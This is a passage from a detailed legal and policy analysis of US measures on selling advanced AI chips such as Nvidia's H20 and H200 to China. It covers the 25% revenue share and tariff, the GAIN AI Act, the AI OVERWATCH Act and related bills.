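Dong argues more broadly that if the revenue share is a tax, the president needs Congress to authorize it, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The Supreme Court distinguishes a tax from a fee that covers the cost of a particular service. A revenue share brings in 10 times as much from a $100 million shipment as from a $10 million one, but reviewing the license does not cost 10 times as much.

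The Constitution's Export Clause bars even Congress from authorizing a tax on exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." House Democrats quoted the clause alongside ECRA's ban on fees in a September 2025 letter to the administration (Office of Representative Linda Sánchez, 2025). Courts decide whether a charge is a tax under the clause by looking at whether it depends on the quantity or value of the goods and how closely it matches the services the government provides. A charge set as a percentage of sales looks like a tax on both counts.

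One point in the H20 deal's favor under the Export Clause was that the chips were made in Taiwan and shipped from there. Some court decisions suggest that the clause protects only goods exported from the United States, though the Supreme Court has not settled the point.

### How the 25% share became an import tariff

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators in December 2026 that he had informed the administration Nvidia would not pay the 15% charge because he saw no legal basis for it, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026). After the testimony, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Trump had then "designed a way to get around the Constitution" for the H200.

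Trump negotiated the new rate directly with Huang. Huang testified that Trump began at 50%, that he himself suggested 15%, and that he accepted the 25% Trump decided on (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed the 25% charge as a tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) explains that the tariff applies to chips within two narrow performance ranges. One range, a TPP from 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4.5 and 5.0 terabytes per second, includes the H200. The other includes AMD's MI325X.

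The tariff works together with the licensing rule that BIS issued the same week:

1. Nvidia applies for a license to sell H200s to a customer in China.
2. The rule requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment, so the chips have to travel from Taiwan to the United States.
3. Customs charges 25% of their value when they enter the country.
4. After the tests, the chips go to China.

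Most American users do not pay because the exemptions cover large data centers, startups, research, consumer electronics, factories and the public sector. Chips that leave the country after testing are not exempt.

This gives the government a better answer to ECRA's ban on fees, because Customs rather than BIS collects the money and does so under a trade law. Dong thinks only the form has changed, since a company still cannot use the license without paying.

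The tariff also shifts the argument over taxation to whether Section 232 covers it, because Congress has given presidents some power to set tariffs. Trump justified the tariff by citing American dependence on foreign chips, but Dong points out that it exempts nearly all the chips Americans import for their own use. The chips bound for China enter the country only because the Trump administration requires it.

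She goes slightly too far in treating the tariff as applying only to those exports. Wilson Sonsini notes that importers also pay it if their use isn't exempt, and the data center exemption covers only data centers with at least 100 megawatts of new demand. Some smaller American operators could therefore owe the tariff, unless the administration uses its power to add exemptions. Huang's account of the bargaining still supports her view of the tariff's purpose, because a rate that a president and a seller negotiate looks more like a price for market access than a measure of the harm imports do.

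The tariff weakens the government's position on the Export Clause. H200s bound for China now ship from the United States, so the government can no longer argue that the chips never pass through the country. The Supreme Court once struck down a tax on insurance for export shipments because the tax fell on the process of exporting. The government could still argue that the tariff is due on import, before exporting begins.

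Moolenaar's concern about incentives remains whichever side is right about the law. The Treasury collects about $25 million on a $100 million shipment if BIS approves it, and nothing if BIS refuses. House Democrats made the same point in a January 2026 letter, published by Representative Amo's office (2026), and called the 25% collection "likely illegal."

### Who could take the payments to court

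Nvidia and AMD have the clearest grounds to sue because they pay the charge, but they also have the least reason to, since paying gets them into a market they want. Huang called access to China "a big gift." BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia would comply with a charge that went through proper procedures and applied to the whole industry. A Cato Institute analysis of the H20 deal suggested that the companies might also fear retribution from the White House.

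Anyone else has to show that the payments cause them a concrete harm that a court ruling would fix. Dong thinks many companies and some states could do this, but each would face difficulties.

| Possible plaintiff | Harm it could claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese buyers, such as Alibaba | Higher prices | They want the chips more than they want a refund |
| Chinese chipmakers, such as Huawei | Sales lost to Nvidia | The license causes the harm, and it might survive without the payment |
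| American cloud and AI companies | Lost Chinese customers, or stronger Chinese rivals | The same, and many of them rely on Nvidia for chips |
| American chip buyers | Delays or higher prices | They must connect a shortage to sales in China |
| States that tax Nvidia | Less corporate income to tax | Without the licenses there would be no income from these sales |

Competitors would have to convince a court that Trump would not have allowed the sales without the money. Dong's evidence is Trump's public statements. The government could answer that Trump would issue the licenses anyway, in which case striking down the charge would make Nvidia a stronger competitor.

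ECRA also shields BIS from the usual kind of lawsuit against a federal agency. Dong argues that courts can still step in when an agency violates a clear, specific prohibition, and she thinks the ban on fees is one. In two earlier challenges to BIS's authority, the plaintiffs could not point to such a prohibition. Members of Congress have little chance of suing in their own names, because the Supreme Court held in 1997 that individual legislators generally cannot sue over a loss of Congress's power.

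No company or state appears to have challenged the chip payments in court by early December 2026. By contrast, 25 states sued in August 2026 over Trump's new tariffs on goods from 60 trading partners, according to Xinhua's *25 U.S. states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs* (2026), and a group of small businesses had already brought its own case. Those tariffs raised costs across the economy, while the chip tariff falls mainly on companies that agreed to it and has so far applied to few chips. Commerce had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for China by November 2026, but BigGo Finance reported that sales had been minimal, so competitors and states have little harm to show a judge.

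## How the GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers first

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have allowed chip sales to China only if no American buyer was still waiting for the chips. Trump's revenue shares instead made the sales conditional on a payment to the government. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed the act on September 2, 2025, as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill. The Senate passed its bill with the provision in October, but negotiators left it out of the final law. By then, sponsors in both houses had rewritten it, largely in response to complaints from chipmakers.

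### What a seller had to certify

The amendment, which appears in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have added a section to ECRA. The section would have made BIS require a license to export advanced AI chips, or products containing them, to any country outside three BIS country groups, which consist mainly of allies and partners.

For some destinations the seller also had to submit a certification with its application. These were countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, and "countries of concern." In this version, a country of concern was one that the Director of National Intelligence believed was hosting, or intended to host, a military or intelligence facility tied to an embargoed country. The seller had to certify that:

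1. it had given US buyers a right of first refusal;
2. it had no backlog of US requests for the same chip or a comparable one;
3. it could not foresee that the export would cause such a backlog, or reduce the capacity of production lines to make the chip for US buyers;
4. it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than US buyers.

To meet the first condition, the seller would have to publish a notice of the terms, including price and quantity, as soon as it decided on a sale. US buyers would then have at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on those terms, and the seller would have to give them priority over the foreign customer. BIS would set up an online portal for the notices and requests.

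If the certification was missing, BIS "shall deny the application." This was stricter than a presumption of denial, which allows exceptions, and the amendment gave the president no power to waive it. Even if the certification was complete, BIS could refuse the sale on security grounds.

### Which chips the rule covered

The amendment covered any chip that met at least one of five technical tests. Two used TPP and performance density, with the same figures that BIS already applied to its second class of chips bound for China. The other three measured how fast the chip could move data to and from its memory, to and from other chips, or both combined.

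The H20 would have met the older limits, as Nvidia intended. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the chip's performance density as 2.9. But its memory is nearly three times as fast as the new limit allows. Wccftech and Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* both give the speed of the link between chips as 900 gigabytes per second.

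| Test in the September amendment | H20 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 2,400 or more, with a density of 1.6 or more | TPP 2,368, density 2.9 | No |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of 3.2 or more | TPP 2,368, density 2.9 | No |
| Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more | 4,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more | 900 GB/s | No |
| Memory and interconnect bandwidth of 1,700 GB/s or more combined | 4,900 GB/s | Yes |

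Memory bandwidth alone was therefore enough to bring the H20 in. It even exceeds the combined limit without any help from the interconnect.

The bandwidth figures match those the Trump administration used in April. Intel told its Chinese customers that month that chips above 1,400, 1,100 or a combined 1,700 gigabytes per second now needed a license, according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025). The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* noted that the H20 far exceeded these limits. Banks and Warren proposed to write into law the limits the administration had used to stop H20 sales before reversing its decision.

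The case for limiting memory bandwidth was that the existing controls dated from a time when inference mattered less. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress shortly before the April ban became public, estimated that the H20 was 20% faster at inference than the restricted H100 and recommended adding memory bandwidth as a control parameter. Critics considered such a limit overreach, and CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected to restricting chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules.

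The September text might not have covered the H20, because it applied the tests to integrated circuits "as defined" in BIS's existing entry for AI chips, and the H20 is not in that entry. Banks and Warren probably meant to borrow only the entry's meaning of "integrated circuit," since the bandwidth tests would have added almost nothing if they applied only to chips already in the entry. John Moolenaar's version for the House, House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), avoided the problem by covering chips in the existing entry and, separately, any chip that met one of the tests.

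Both September texts also opened with a "sense of Congress," a statement of opinion with no legal force. It called on Commerce to deny licenses for the most powerful chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a threshold the H200 meets. But the binding part of the Senate amendment had no upper limit on performance, so Nvidia could have applied to sell even the H200 or a Blackwell chip to China if it could make the certification.

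### An order for 10,000 H20s

Suppose a Chinese internet company wants 10,000 H20s. Institute for Progress put Chinese orders for about 1.3 million H20s at $16 billion, or roughly $12,000 each, so this order is worth about $120 million. Under the September text, the sale would go like this:

1. Nvidia decides to make the sale and posts a notice offering 10,000 H20s at $12,000 each.
2. Within 15 business days, an American cloud company asks for 4,000 of them at that price. It does not have to take the whole lot.
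3. Nvidia gives the American company preference, which leaves 6,000 for the Chinese buyer. If other Americans had asked for 6,000 between them, BIS's rules would have let them combine their requests, and nothing would be left.
4. Nvidia checks whether it can make the other three certifications for the remaining 6,000.
5. If it can, it applies for a license and BIS reviews the sale. If it can't, BIS has to refuse.

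If the chips are already in a warehouse, Nvidia can ship 4,000 to the American company right away, and the Chinese buyer loses only those. If Nvidia still has to make them, the American company's request may count as a backlog. The September text did not specify how long a request had to go unfilled before it counted as one. Three days after Banks and Warren proposed the amendment, John Neuffer (2025), president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned congressional leaders in a letter that normal production time could count as a backlog, since many chips are made to order and take a long time to produce.

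A small unfilled request could also stop a large sale. If an American university were waiting for 50 H20s, Nvidia could not certify that it had no backlog, and it could not ship any of the 6,000 chips to China until it had dealt with the university's request.

The word "comparable" mattered even more. American companies that can buy an H200 or a Blackwell chip have little reason to want an H20, and Neuffer noted that some of the chips the bill covered had limited demand in the United States. A right of first refusal on H20s might have changed very little. But if BIS treated Blackwell chips as comparable to H20s, unfilled American orders for Blackwells would have blocked the H20 order even if no American had asked for an H20.

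The backlog condition would also have closed a gap in the right of first refusal, which only let Americans match the foreign price. A Chinese buyer with few alternatives might have agreed to $20,000 a chip, and Nvidia could have offered Americans the same price, knowing none would pay it. The backlog condition would still have required Nvidia to certify that no Americans were waiting for chips.

### How the House sponsors narrowed it

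Moolenaar's September amendment was otherwise close to the Senate's. On October 31 he and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a new version as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). The bill kept the right of first refusal and the mandatory denial but changed most of the clauses that chipmakers had attacked.

| | Senate amendment, September | House bill, October |
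|---|---|---|
| License requirement | Exports to most of the world | Sales to companies located or headquartered in a country of concern, or with a parent company there |
| Countries under the priority rule | Those under a US arms embargo, and hosts of their bases | Those on two BIS lists of embargoed and similar countries, plus Hong Kong and Macau |
| Backlog | No definition | A formal order or request that the seller cannot fill within normal lead times |
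| Foreseeable harm to US supply | No time limit | What the seller could reasonably foresee for the next 12 months |
| US buyer's duty | To make a request | To take "material steps" to buy within 15 business days of asking |
| Chips | Any that met a technical test | Only those designed or marketed for data centers |
| US companies' data centers abroad | No special treatment | Exemption from some license rules for "trusted" companies |

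Neuffer complained that the September text would extend license requirements to more than 140 additional countries. *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025) quotes Banks insisting that the bill would "not restrict chip exports to our allies." Many countries not under embargo would have faced new paperwork, as Neuffer said, but the priority rule did not apply to most of them, which supports Banks's claim.

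The House bill dropped the worldwide license requirement. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counts about two dozen countries of concern under the later text. The change was likely to reassure Republicans who shared the administration's goal of selling American AI technology around the world.

The September text applied the priority rule based on where the chips were going, so it would not normally have covered a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia. The House bill was broader in this respect because it looked at the buyer instead, and it counted a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary as Chinese. China hawks had reason to like this change, since a Chinese company could otherwise avoid the rule by having the chips delivered abroad.

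The definition of a backlog was meant to help the chipmakers. In the example, the American company's request for 4,000 chips would no longer block the other 6,000 as long as Nvidia was delivering on a normal schedule. But the definition measured delays against "commercially standard" lead times. If every customer waits a year for a popular chip, a year might become the standard, and even the worst shortages could produce no backlog. The sponsors left it to BIS to write guidance on this.

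Neuffer had also warned that any American could halt an export indefinitely just by signaling interest in the chips. A competitor could have done so to hurt Nvidia, or an activist to keep chips out of China. The House bill required buyers to follow through on their requests, and required BIS to set conditions under which a sale could go ahead if a request was not in good faith.

Another new clause barred federal officials from choosing among American buyers, which was likely to appeal to conservatives opposed to the government allocating chips. The choice would presumably have stayed with Nvidia, an advantage for a company whose customers already worried about offending it. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, said AI companies were reluctant to discuss it because Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line," according to Transformer's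 *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*.

Neuffer had also complained that the September text would cover chips for gaming consoles. Limiting the bill to data-center chips resolved that complaint and left makers of consumer electronics with much less reason to oppose the legislation.

The exemption for trusted companies had little to do with priority for American buyers. It would have let an American cloud company send chips to its own data centers abroad without some of the licenses it would otherwise need, provided that the country was not a country of concern and the company kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company had to:

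- protect the chips against theft and diversion;
- keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States;
- have no more than 10% of its ownership in the hands of entities from countries of concern;
- submit to a yearly audit or attest that it was complying.

This gave the largest cloud companies a reason to support the bill even if they could already get all the chips they wanted. In mid-November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon had joined Microsoft in backing it, that the AI company Anthropic also supported it, and that Meta and Google had taken no position, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025) reported that the supporters liked the exemption. As large buyers of AI chips, they also stood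 to gain from the priority rule, so it is hard to tell how much the exemption mattered.

### The Senate's November bill

On November 6 Banks and Warren introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), with Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons. They adopted most of the House changes and made further concessions. Sellers would not have to publish prices, customers' names, contract terms or delivery schedules, which Neuffer had called confidential business information. The priority rule also would not apply to chips that a company designed and made only for its own use. That could help companies such as Google and Amazon, which have developed their own AI chips, although they also let cloud customers use them.

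But the senators made the backlog test tougher by describing a comparable chip as one that used a "substantially similar production process, infrastructure, or supply." Nvidia had maintained that selling the H20 did not affect its ability to supply its other products, Transformer reported. Under the new wording, differences in how the chips were used would have mattered less, as long as the chips competed for the same factories and parts.

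Supporters of the bill had evidence from Khan and colleagues, who found that Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same high-bandwidth memory, manufacturing capacity and advanced packaging, the process that joins processor and memory. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) made the same point about the H20 in a September letter. In September, the bill's certification on lost capacity covered only production of the chip that the seller wanted to export. The senators later extended it to similar chips.

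Both later bills dropped the statement that chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more should not go to China. A month after the senators introduced their bill, Trump approved sales of the H200 to China.

The bills also limited BIS's power to change the thresholds. Neuffer had objected that the September text would freeze limits that were already out of date. In reply, the sponsors let BIS add new technical parameters after two years under the House bill and three under the Senate's, but did not let it raise or remove the existing ones. Under either bill, an administration would have needed a new law to raise a threshold and so free a chip from the priority rule.

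### The sponsors' argument

On Steve Bannon's podcast, Banks called the proposal "simply an American first amendment," according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). He said companies should not be able to export a chip to China if Americans were waiting for it. In *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren emphasized small businesses and startups, which she did not want to "wait in line behind China's tech giants." In principle, small buyers had the most to gain because they lack the bargaining power of a company that orders hundreds of thousands of chips.

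The argument assumed that Americans wanted more advanced chips than the industry could make, and that chips for China used capacity that could otherwise produce chips for Americans. If both were true, each sale to China left some American buyer waiting longer. MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, which announced the support of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. can't use." Nvidia denied that there was a shortage.

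People could accept this argument without agreeing that the H20 was dangerous. That made the bill easier for Republicans to support, because they could restrict sales to China under Trump's own "America First" slogan without saying he had been wrong to allow them. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill aims to protect America’s leadership in AI chips* (2025) quotes Moolenaar calling the bill "an America First Chip Policy in action." In the same article, Krishnamoorthi also connected it to security, saying American growth should come before helping the Chinese Communist Party's "military modernization and human rights abuses."

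The rule had an obvious weakness as a security measure, because it depended on how many Americans were waiting for chips and not on what China could do with them. If American supply caught up with demand, the bill itself would no longer block sales to China, however powerful the chips or large the orders. Moolenaar's August proposal to Lutnick had instead tied the limits to China's own capability. Someone who mainly feared Chinese military AI would want his limits, or an outright ban, in addition to the priority rule.

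### When priority amounts to a ban

The rule's effect on China would have depended on the balance of supply and demand. Let *S* be the number of chips a company can supply over some period, and *U* the number that American buyers want at the going price. If the chips are interchangeable and Americans come first, then the most the company can export to China is:

exports = *S* − *U*, or zero if *U* is larger than *S*

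Suppose Nvidia can supply 100,000 chips. If Americans want 90,000, China can have the other 10,000, but if Americans want 100,000 or more, China gets none. A priority rule is therefore a modest limit when there are chips to spare, but it becomes a ban once American demand takes up the whole supply.

The September text of the GAIN AI Act included a finding that demand for advanced AI chips "far exceeds the supply." If this was true, Nvidia could not honestly have certified that it had no backlog, and BIS would have had to refuse every application. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Transformer that since 2022 there had been many more willing customers than Nvidia chips. If he was right, the shortage had already lasted three years, and the ban could have lasted as long as the AI boom. The sponsors were fairly open about this. Their statement of policy called for restricting exports of less advanced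 chips to countries of concern "so long as United States entities are waiting."

Neuffer thought it would be "virtually impossible" for any company to make the certification in the September text, whatever the state of supply, because the terms were so loose. The October and November changes weakened his argument by excluding casual requests and normal production times. They helped a company with a real shortage much less, and the Senate's wording on comparable chips made that company's position worse.

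A seller could have escaped the ban by raising its prices until American demand fell enough to clear the queue. Nvidia could also have tried to persuade BIS that its lead times were normal. The company would have filled out its own certification, and BIS would have written the guidance for judging it. The commerce secretary, who oversees BIS, had approved the H20 sales. An administration that wanted the exports could have interpreted "comparable" narrowly and "commercially standard" broadly.

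The later bills made this harder by basing the forecast of shortages on information known to the company, including what it told investors. Transformer reported that Jensen Huang had said on an earnings call, "The buzz is, everything is sold out." Nvidia later said that renting chips through the cloud was different from buying them. Under either bill, a company that had told investors that demand was overwhelming would have found it awkward to tell BIS that it expected no backlog. Both bills also required the regulations to include penalties for misrepresentation.

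Banks later said the administration had adopted the bill's "core principles" in its January 2026 rule on the H200 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

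## Bills for congressional review or an outright ban

The GAIN AI Act would have set a condition for chip sales to China and left BIS to judge whether each seller had met it. Other legislators wanted Congress to review each license before BIS issued it, or to ban the strongest chips outright. Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump approved H200 sales to China. He wanted Congress to oversee AI chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales," according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025).

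Six Republicans joined him, including Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. Crawford said the United States "must starve China of the compute they need to compete." A review procedure would do that only if it stopped most sales, so at least some sponsors expected the bill to do more than give Congress a chance to comment.

### The bill as introduced

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) required a license for every sale of a "covered" chip to a company that was based in a country of concern or had a parent company there. The countries were China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The technical tests included the GAIN AI Act's memory and interconnect limits, which this time clearly applied to chips outside BIS's existing entry. The H20 was therefore covered on memory bandwidth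 alone. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) described the bill as covering any chip at least as capable as the H20.

At least 30 days before approving a license, BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees:

- the number and type of chips, the buyer and the license conditions;
- a certification that enforceable safeguards would keep the buyer from helping China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations;
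- a certification that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers;
- a certification that the sale would not reduce America's lead over China in installed computing power;
- an assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips.

If Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale within the 30 days, BIS could not issue the license.

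BIS's January 2026 rule for the H200 requires the exporter to certify that the chips will not serve military users. Mast's bill would also require BIS itself to explain how its conditions dealt with China's policy of military-civil fusion.

The certification on computing power was even harder to make honestly. Let *U* be America's installed computing power, *C* China's, and *x* the computing power of the chips in the proposed sale. Then for any sale at all:

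*U* / (*C* + *x*) < *U* / *C*

Read literally, the clause would have blocked all sales, because every export reduces the American lead a little, whether measured as a ratio or as a difference. The supply certification was almost as strict, because it required BIS to confirm that there was enough high-bandwidth memory and other parts to meet "the entirety of the demand" from American buyers. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that endorsed the bill, made the same argument for this requirement as the GAIN AI Act's sponsors had made for theirs.

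An administration that wanted to sell would presumably have decided that a small effect was not adverse, and the bill did not assign an outside body to check that decision. Officials would still have had to send their written reasoning to two committees.

The bill also canceled every existing license for covered chips in countries of concern and required BIS to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy on chip exports. With the 30 days' notice, the first new license could come no sooner than 44 days after the strategy. The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could shorten the freeze by submitting it quickly. But the strategy had to include an intelligence assessment of whether access to American chips would lead Beijing to slow its own chip program. The expectation that it would was one of the administration's main reasons for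 allowing sales.

### The January amendments

On January 21, 2026, the committee adopted a new version that Mast had worked out with Democrats. According to Khawam, it divided chips into two groups. The H200 and AMD's MI325X remained covered chips, subject to notice and a possible joint resolution. Stronger chips became "restricted," and BIS had to refuse any license to sell them to a country of concern. The president could not waive the ban.

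The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast offered in June, has the same two groups and gives the exact limits. It restricted chips with a TPP of at least 21,000, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, fell below the first limit, while the B30A, a Blackwell chip, was well above it.

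The ban was stricter for chips that first went on the market after January 1, 2026, starting at a TPP of 4,800, or lower if the chip was dense enough. Nvidia could apply to sell the H200, which dates from 2024, but not a new chip with the same performance. Khawam says this would stop companies from designing future chips around the rules, as Nvidia had done with the H20.

The June text's ban on new chips was based only on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, not memory. Nvidia could have built a successor to the H20 with the same TPP and density but much faster memory, and the ban would not have applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would still have had to notify Congress, because the chip would have counted as covered.

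The sponsors also lengthened the period during which BIS could not change the thresholds, from 18 months to 24, starting the day the administration submitted its strategy. Khawam notes that this period would cover most of what remained of Trump's second term. After that, BIS could change the thresholds if other departments agreed, it consulted Congress 30 days ahead, and the change did not harm national security.

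Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* called the result a two-year ban on Blackwell sales to China. Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) was more accurate in saying "at least two years," because the ban would have continued past two years unless BIS then raised the thresholds.

Two other changes made the bill stricter. Congress would get 60 days instead of 30 for notices sent around the summer recess. The State Department could also add other embargoed countries to the list, a change Mast said he had arranged with technical help from the administration. The bill kept an exemption for trusted American cloud companies much like the one in the GAIN AI Act.

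### The committee vote

The committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present. Mast said he believed everyone there accepted that the country was in "an AI arms race," and his main argument was that Congress should want to know what the "AI arms dealers" planned to sell. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* quotes him as saying that he would have no business interfering with Nvidia's sales if the chips were only for Xbox games. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), he named Alibaba and Tencent as military companies that wanted to buy millions of chips.

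Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, preferred a direct ban on the H200 but accepted the bill because it would delay H200 sales, allow Congress to review them, and keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least two years. *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, also links the Democrats' support to the new ban.

Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, both Republicans, voted no without explaining why at the meeting. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted present. He worried that the bill would make Congress a regulator, a job he said it did badly, and that a review at the end of the licensing process could delay production. He suggested moving the review to the start.

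Despite the lopsided vote, the parties disagreed about the H200. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that selling the chip to China endangered national security. The statement would have had no legal force, but Republicans voted it down on party lines. They were willing to give Congress a say in future sales, but not to call Trump's decision dangerous. Mast said the statement would have disregarded the security conditions in his bill.

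The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed the bill, and several Republicans spent part of the meeting answering an online campaign against it. A floor vote depended largely on Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, who had not taken a position.

### The alternatives

Some legislators wanted Congress to ban advanced chip sales by law instead of reviewing them one at a time. On December 4, 2025, four days before Trump approved H200 sales to China, Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act. For 30 months, it would have required the Commerce Department to deny licenses for any chips more powerful than those China could already buy.

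Meeks introduced his own ban, the *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), on the same day as Mast's bill. Meeks's bill covered the H200, and all 13 original cosponsors were Democrats.

Two older bills concerned enforcement. The Chip Security Act would require export-controlled AI chips to include a way to verify their location, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025). The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the use of chips over a network, since a Chinese company that rents computing power from a foreign data center does not receive an export. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes both bills as attempts to close gaps in controls that had focused on physical chips, and lists smuggling among the problems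 that still weaken those controls.

The Chip Security Act advanced further in 2026, when senators agreed to include it and the AI OVERWATCH Act in a package of amendments to the defense bill, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Mechanism | Waiver or other flexibility | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE Chips Act | Senators Pete Ricketts (R) and Chris Coons (D) | Commerce refuses licenses for stronger chips for 30 months | Commerce could change the rules after 30 months, with a month's notice to Congress | Introduced in the Senate, December 2025 |
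| Meeks's ban | Rep. Gregory Meeks (D) | Bans sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200, to countries of concern | Easier transfers to approved American companies abroad | Referred to House Foreign Affairs, with no committee vote by January 21, 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Sen. Tom Cotton (R) and Rep. Bill Huizenga (R) | Chips must allow location checks | Commerce would settle the technical requirements | Senate defense bill amendments, 2026 |
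| Remote Access Security Act | Rep. Mike Lawler (R) | Commerce could require licenses for cloud access | Commerce would decide when to use the power | Passed the House, January 2026 |

The enforcement bills could work alongside either a ban or a policy of allowing sales. A location check can reveal that a chip has left a licensed data center, but it can't show who is using a chip that stays there. It would do little about a Chinese company that lawfully trains a model the military later adopts. Cloud controls would address that problem more directly, but the Remote Access Security Act would only authorize Commerce to impose them, and an administration that favored sales could choose not to.

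Either bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to become law. A ban would then block advanced chip sales to China until the law changed. Under a review law, each sale would go ahead unless Congress stopped it, so supporters of review would have to win again every time they wanted to block a license.

### What it takes to override a veto

A president who has approved a sale will probably veto a resolution against it. The table shows the votes needed to override a veto. It uses the party strengths from the 2024 elections, counts the Senate's two independents as Democrats, and assumes that every member votes.

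| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 435 | 100 |
| Votes to pass the resolution | 218 | 51 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Votes that sustain a veto | 146 | 34 |
| Republicans needed if all Democrats vote to override | 75 of 220 | 20 of 53 |

Trump could therefore save a sale with the support of only 34 of the 53 Republican senators, regardless of the House vote.

In committee, 42 of 45 members supported the AI OVERWATCH Act, far more than two-thirds. But they voted to give Congress a power, without using it against any particular sale. The Republicans who rejected Amo's statement on the H200 might not have voted to cancel an H200 license that Trump had personally defended.

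Time was also short. The original bill adopted the Senate's procedure for arms sales, which gives a committee 10 days to report on a resolution before supporters can ask the full Senate to take it up. If everyone moved quickly, the 30 days might go like this:

1. On day 1, a senator introduces the resolution, and the committee holds it until day 11.
2. The Senate and House pass it by day 15 and send it to the president.
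3. The president has 10 days to act, not counting Sundays, and vetoes it on day 26 or 27.
4. Both houses have about three days left to override him.

The House would have to act as quickly as the Senate, but without the same special procedures. Its committee could stop the resolution by not reporting it, because the bill gave supporters no special way to bring it to the floor. If Congress missed the deadline, it could still pass a law against the sale later, but by then China might have the chips.

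Congress could already block a chip sale by passing a law, so the joint resolution added little. The Senate procedure was more useful because it limited debate to 10 hours and let 51 senators pass a resolution without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. That would help them force a public vote and a veto, but it would do little to help them block the sale, since the 67 votes needed to override a veto would also be enough to end debate.

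The sponsors later dropped parts of this review process. Mast's June text kept the joint resolution but not the special procedures. In April, Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which had no joint resolution clause but kept the notice, the certifications, the 30-day wait and the ban on stronger chips.

### The record on arms sales

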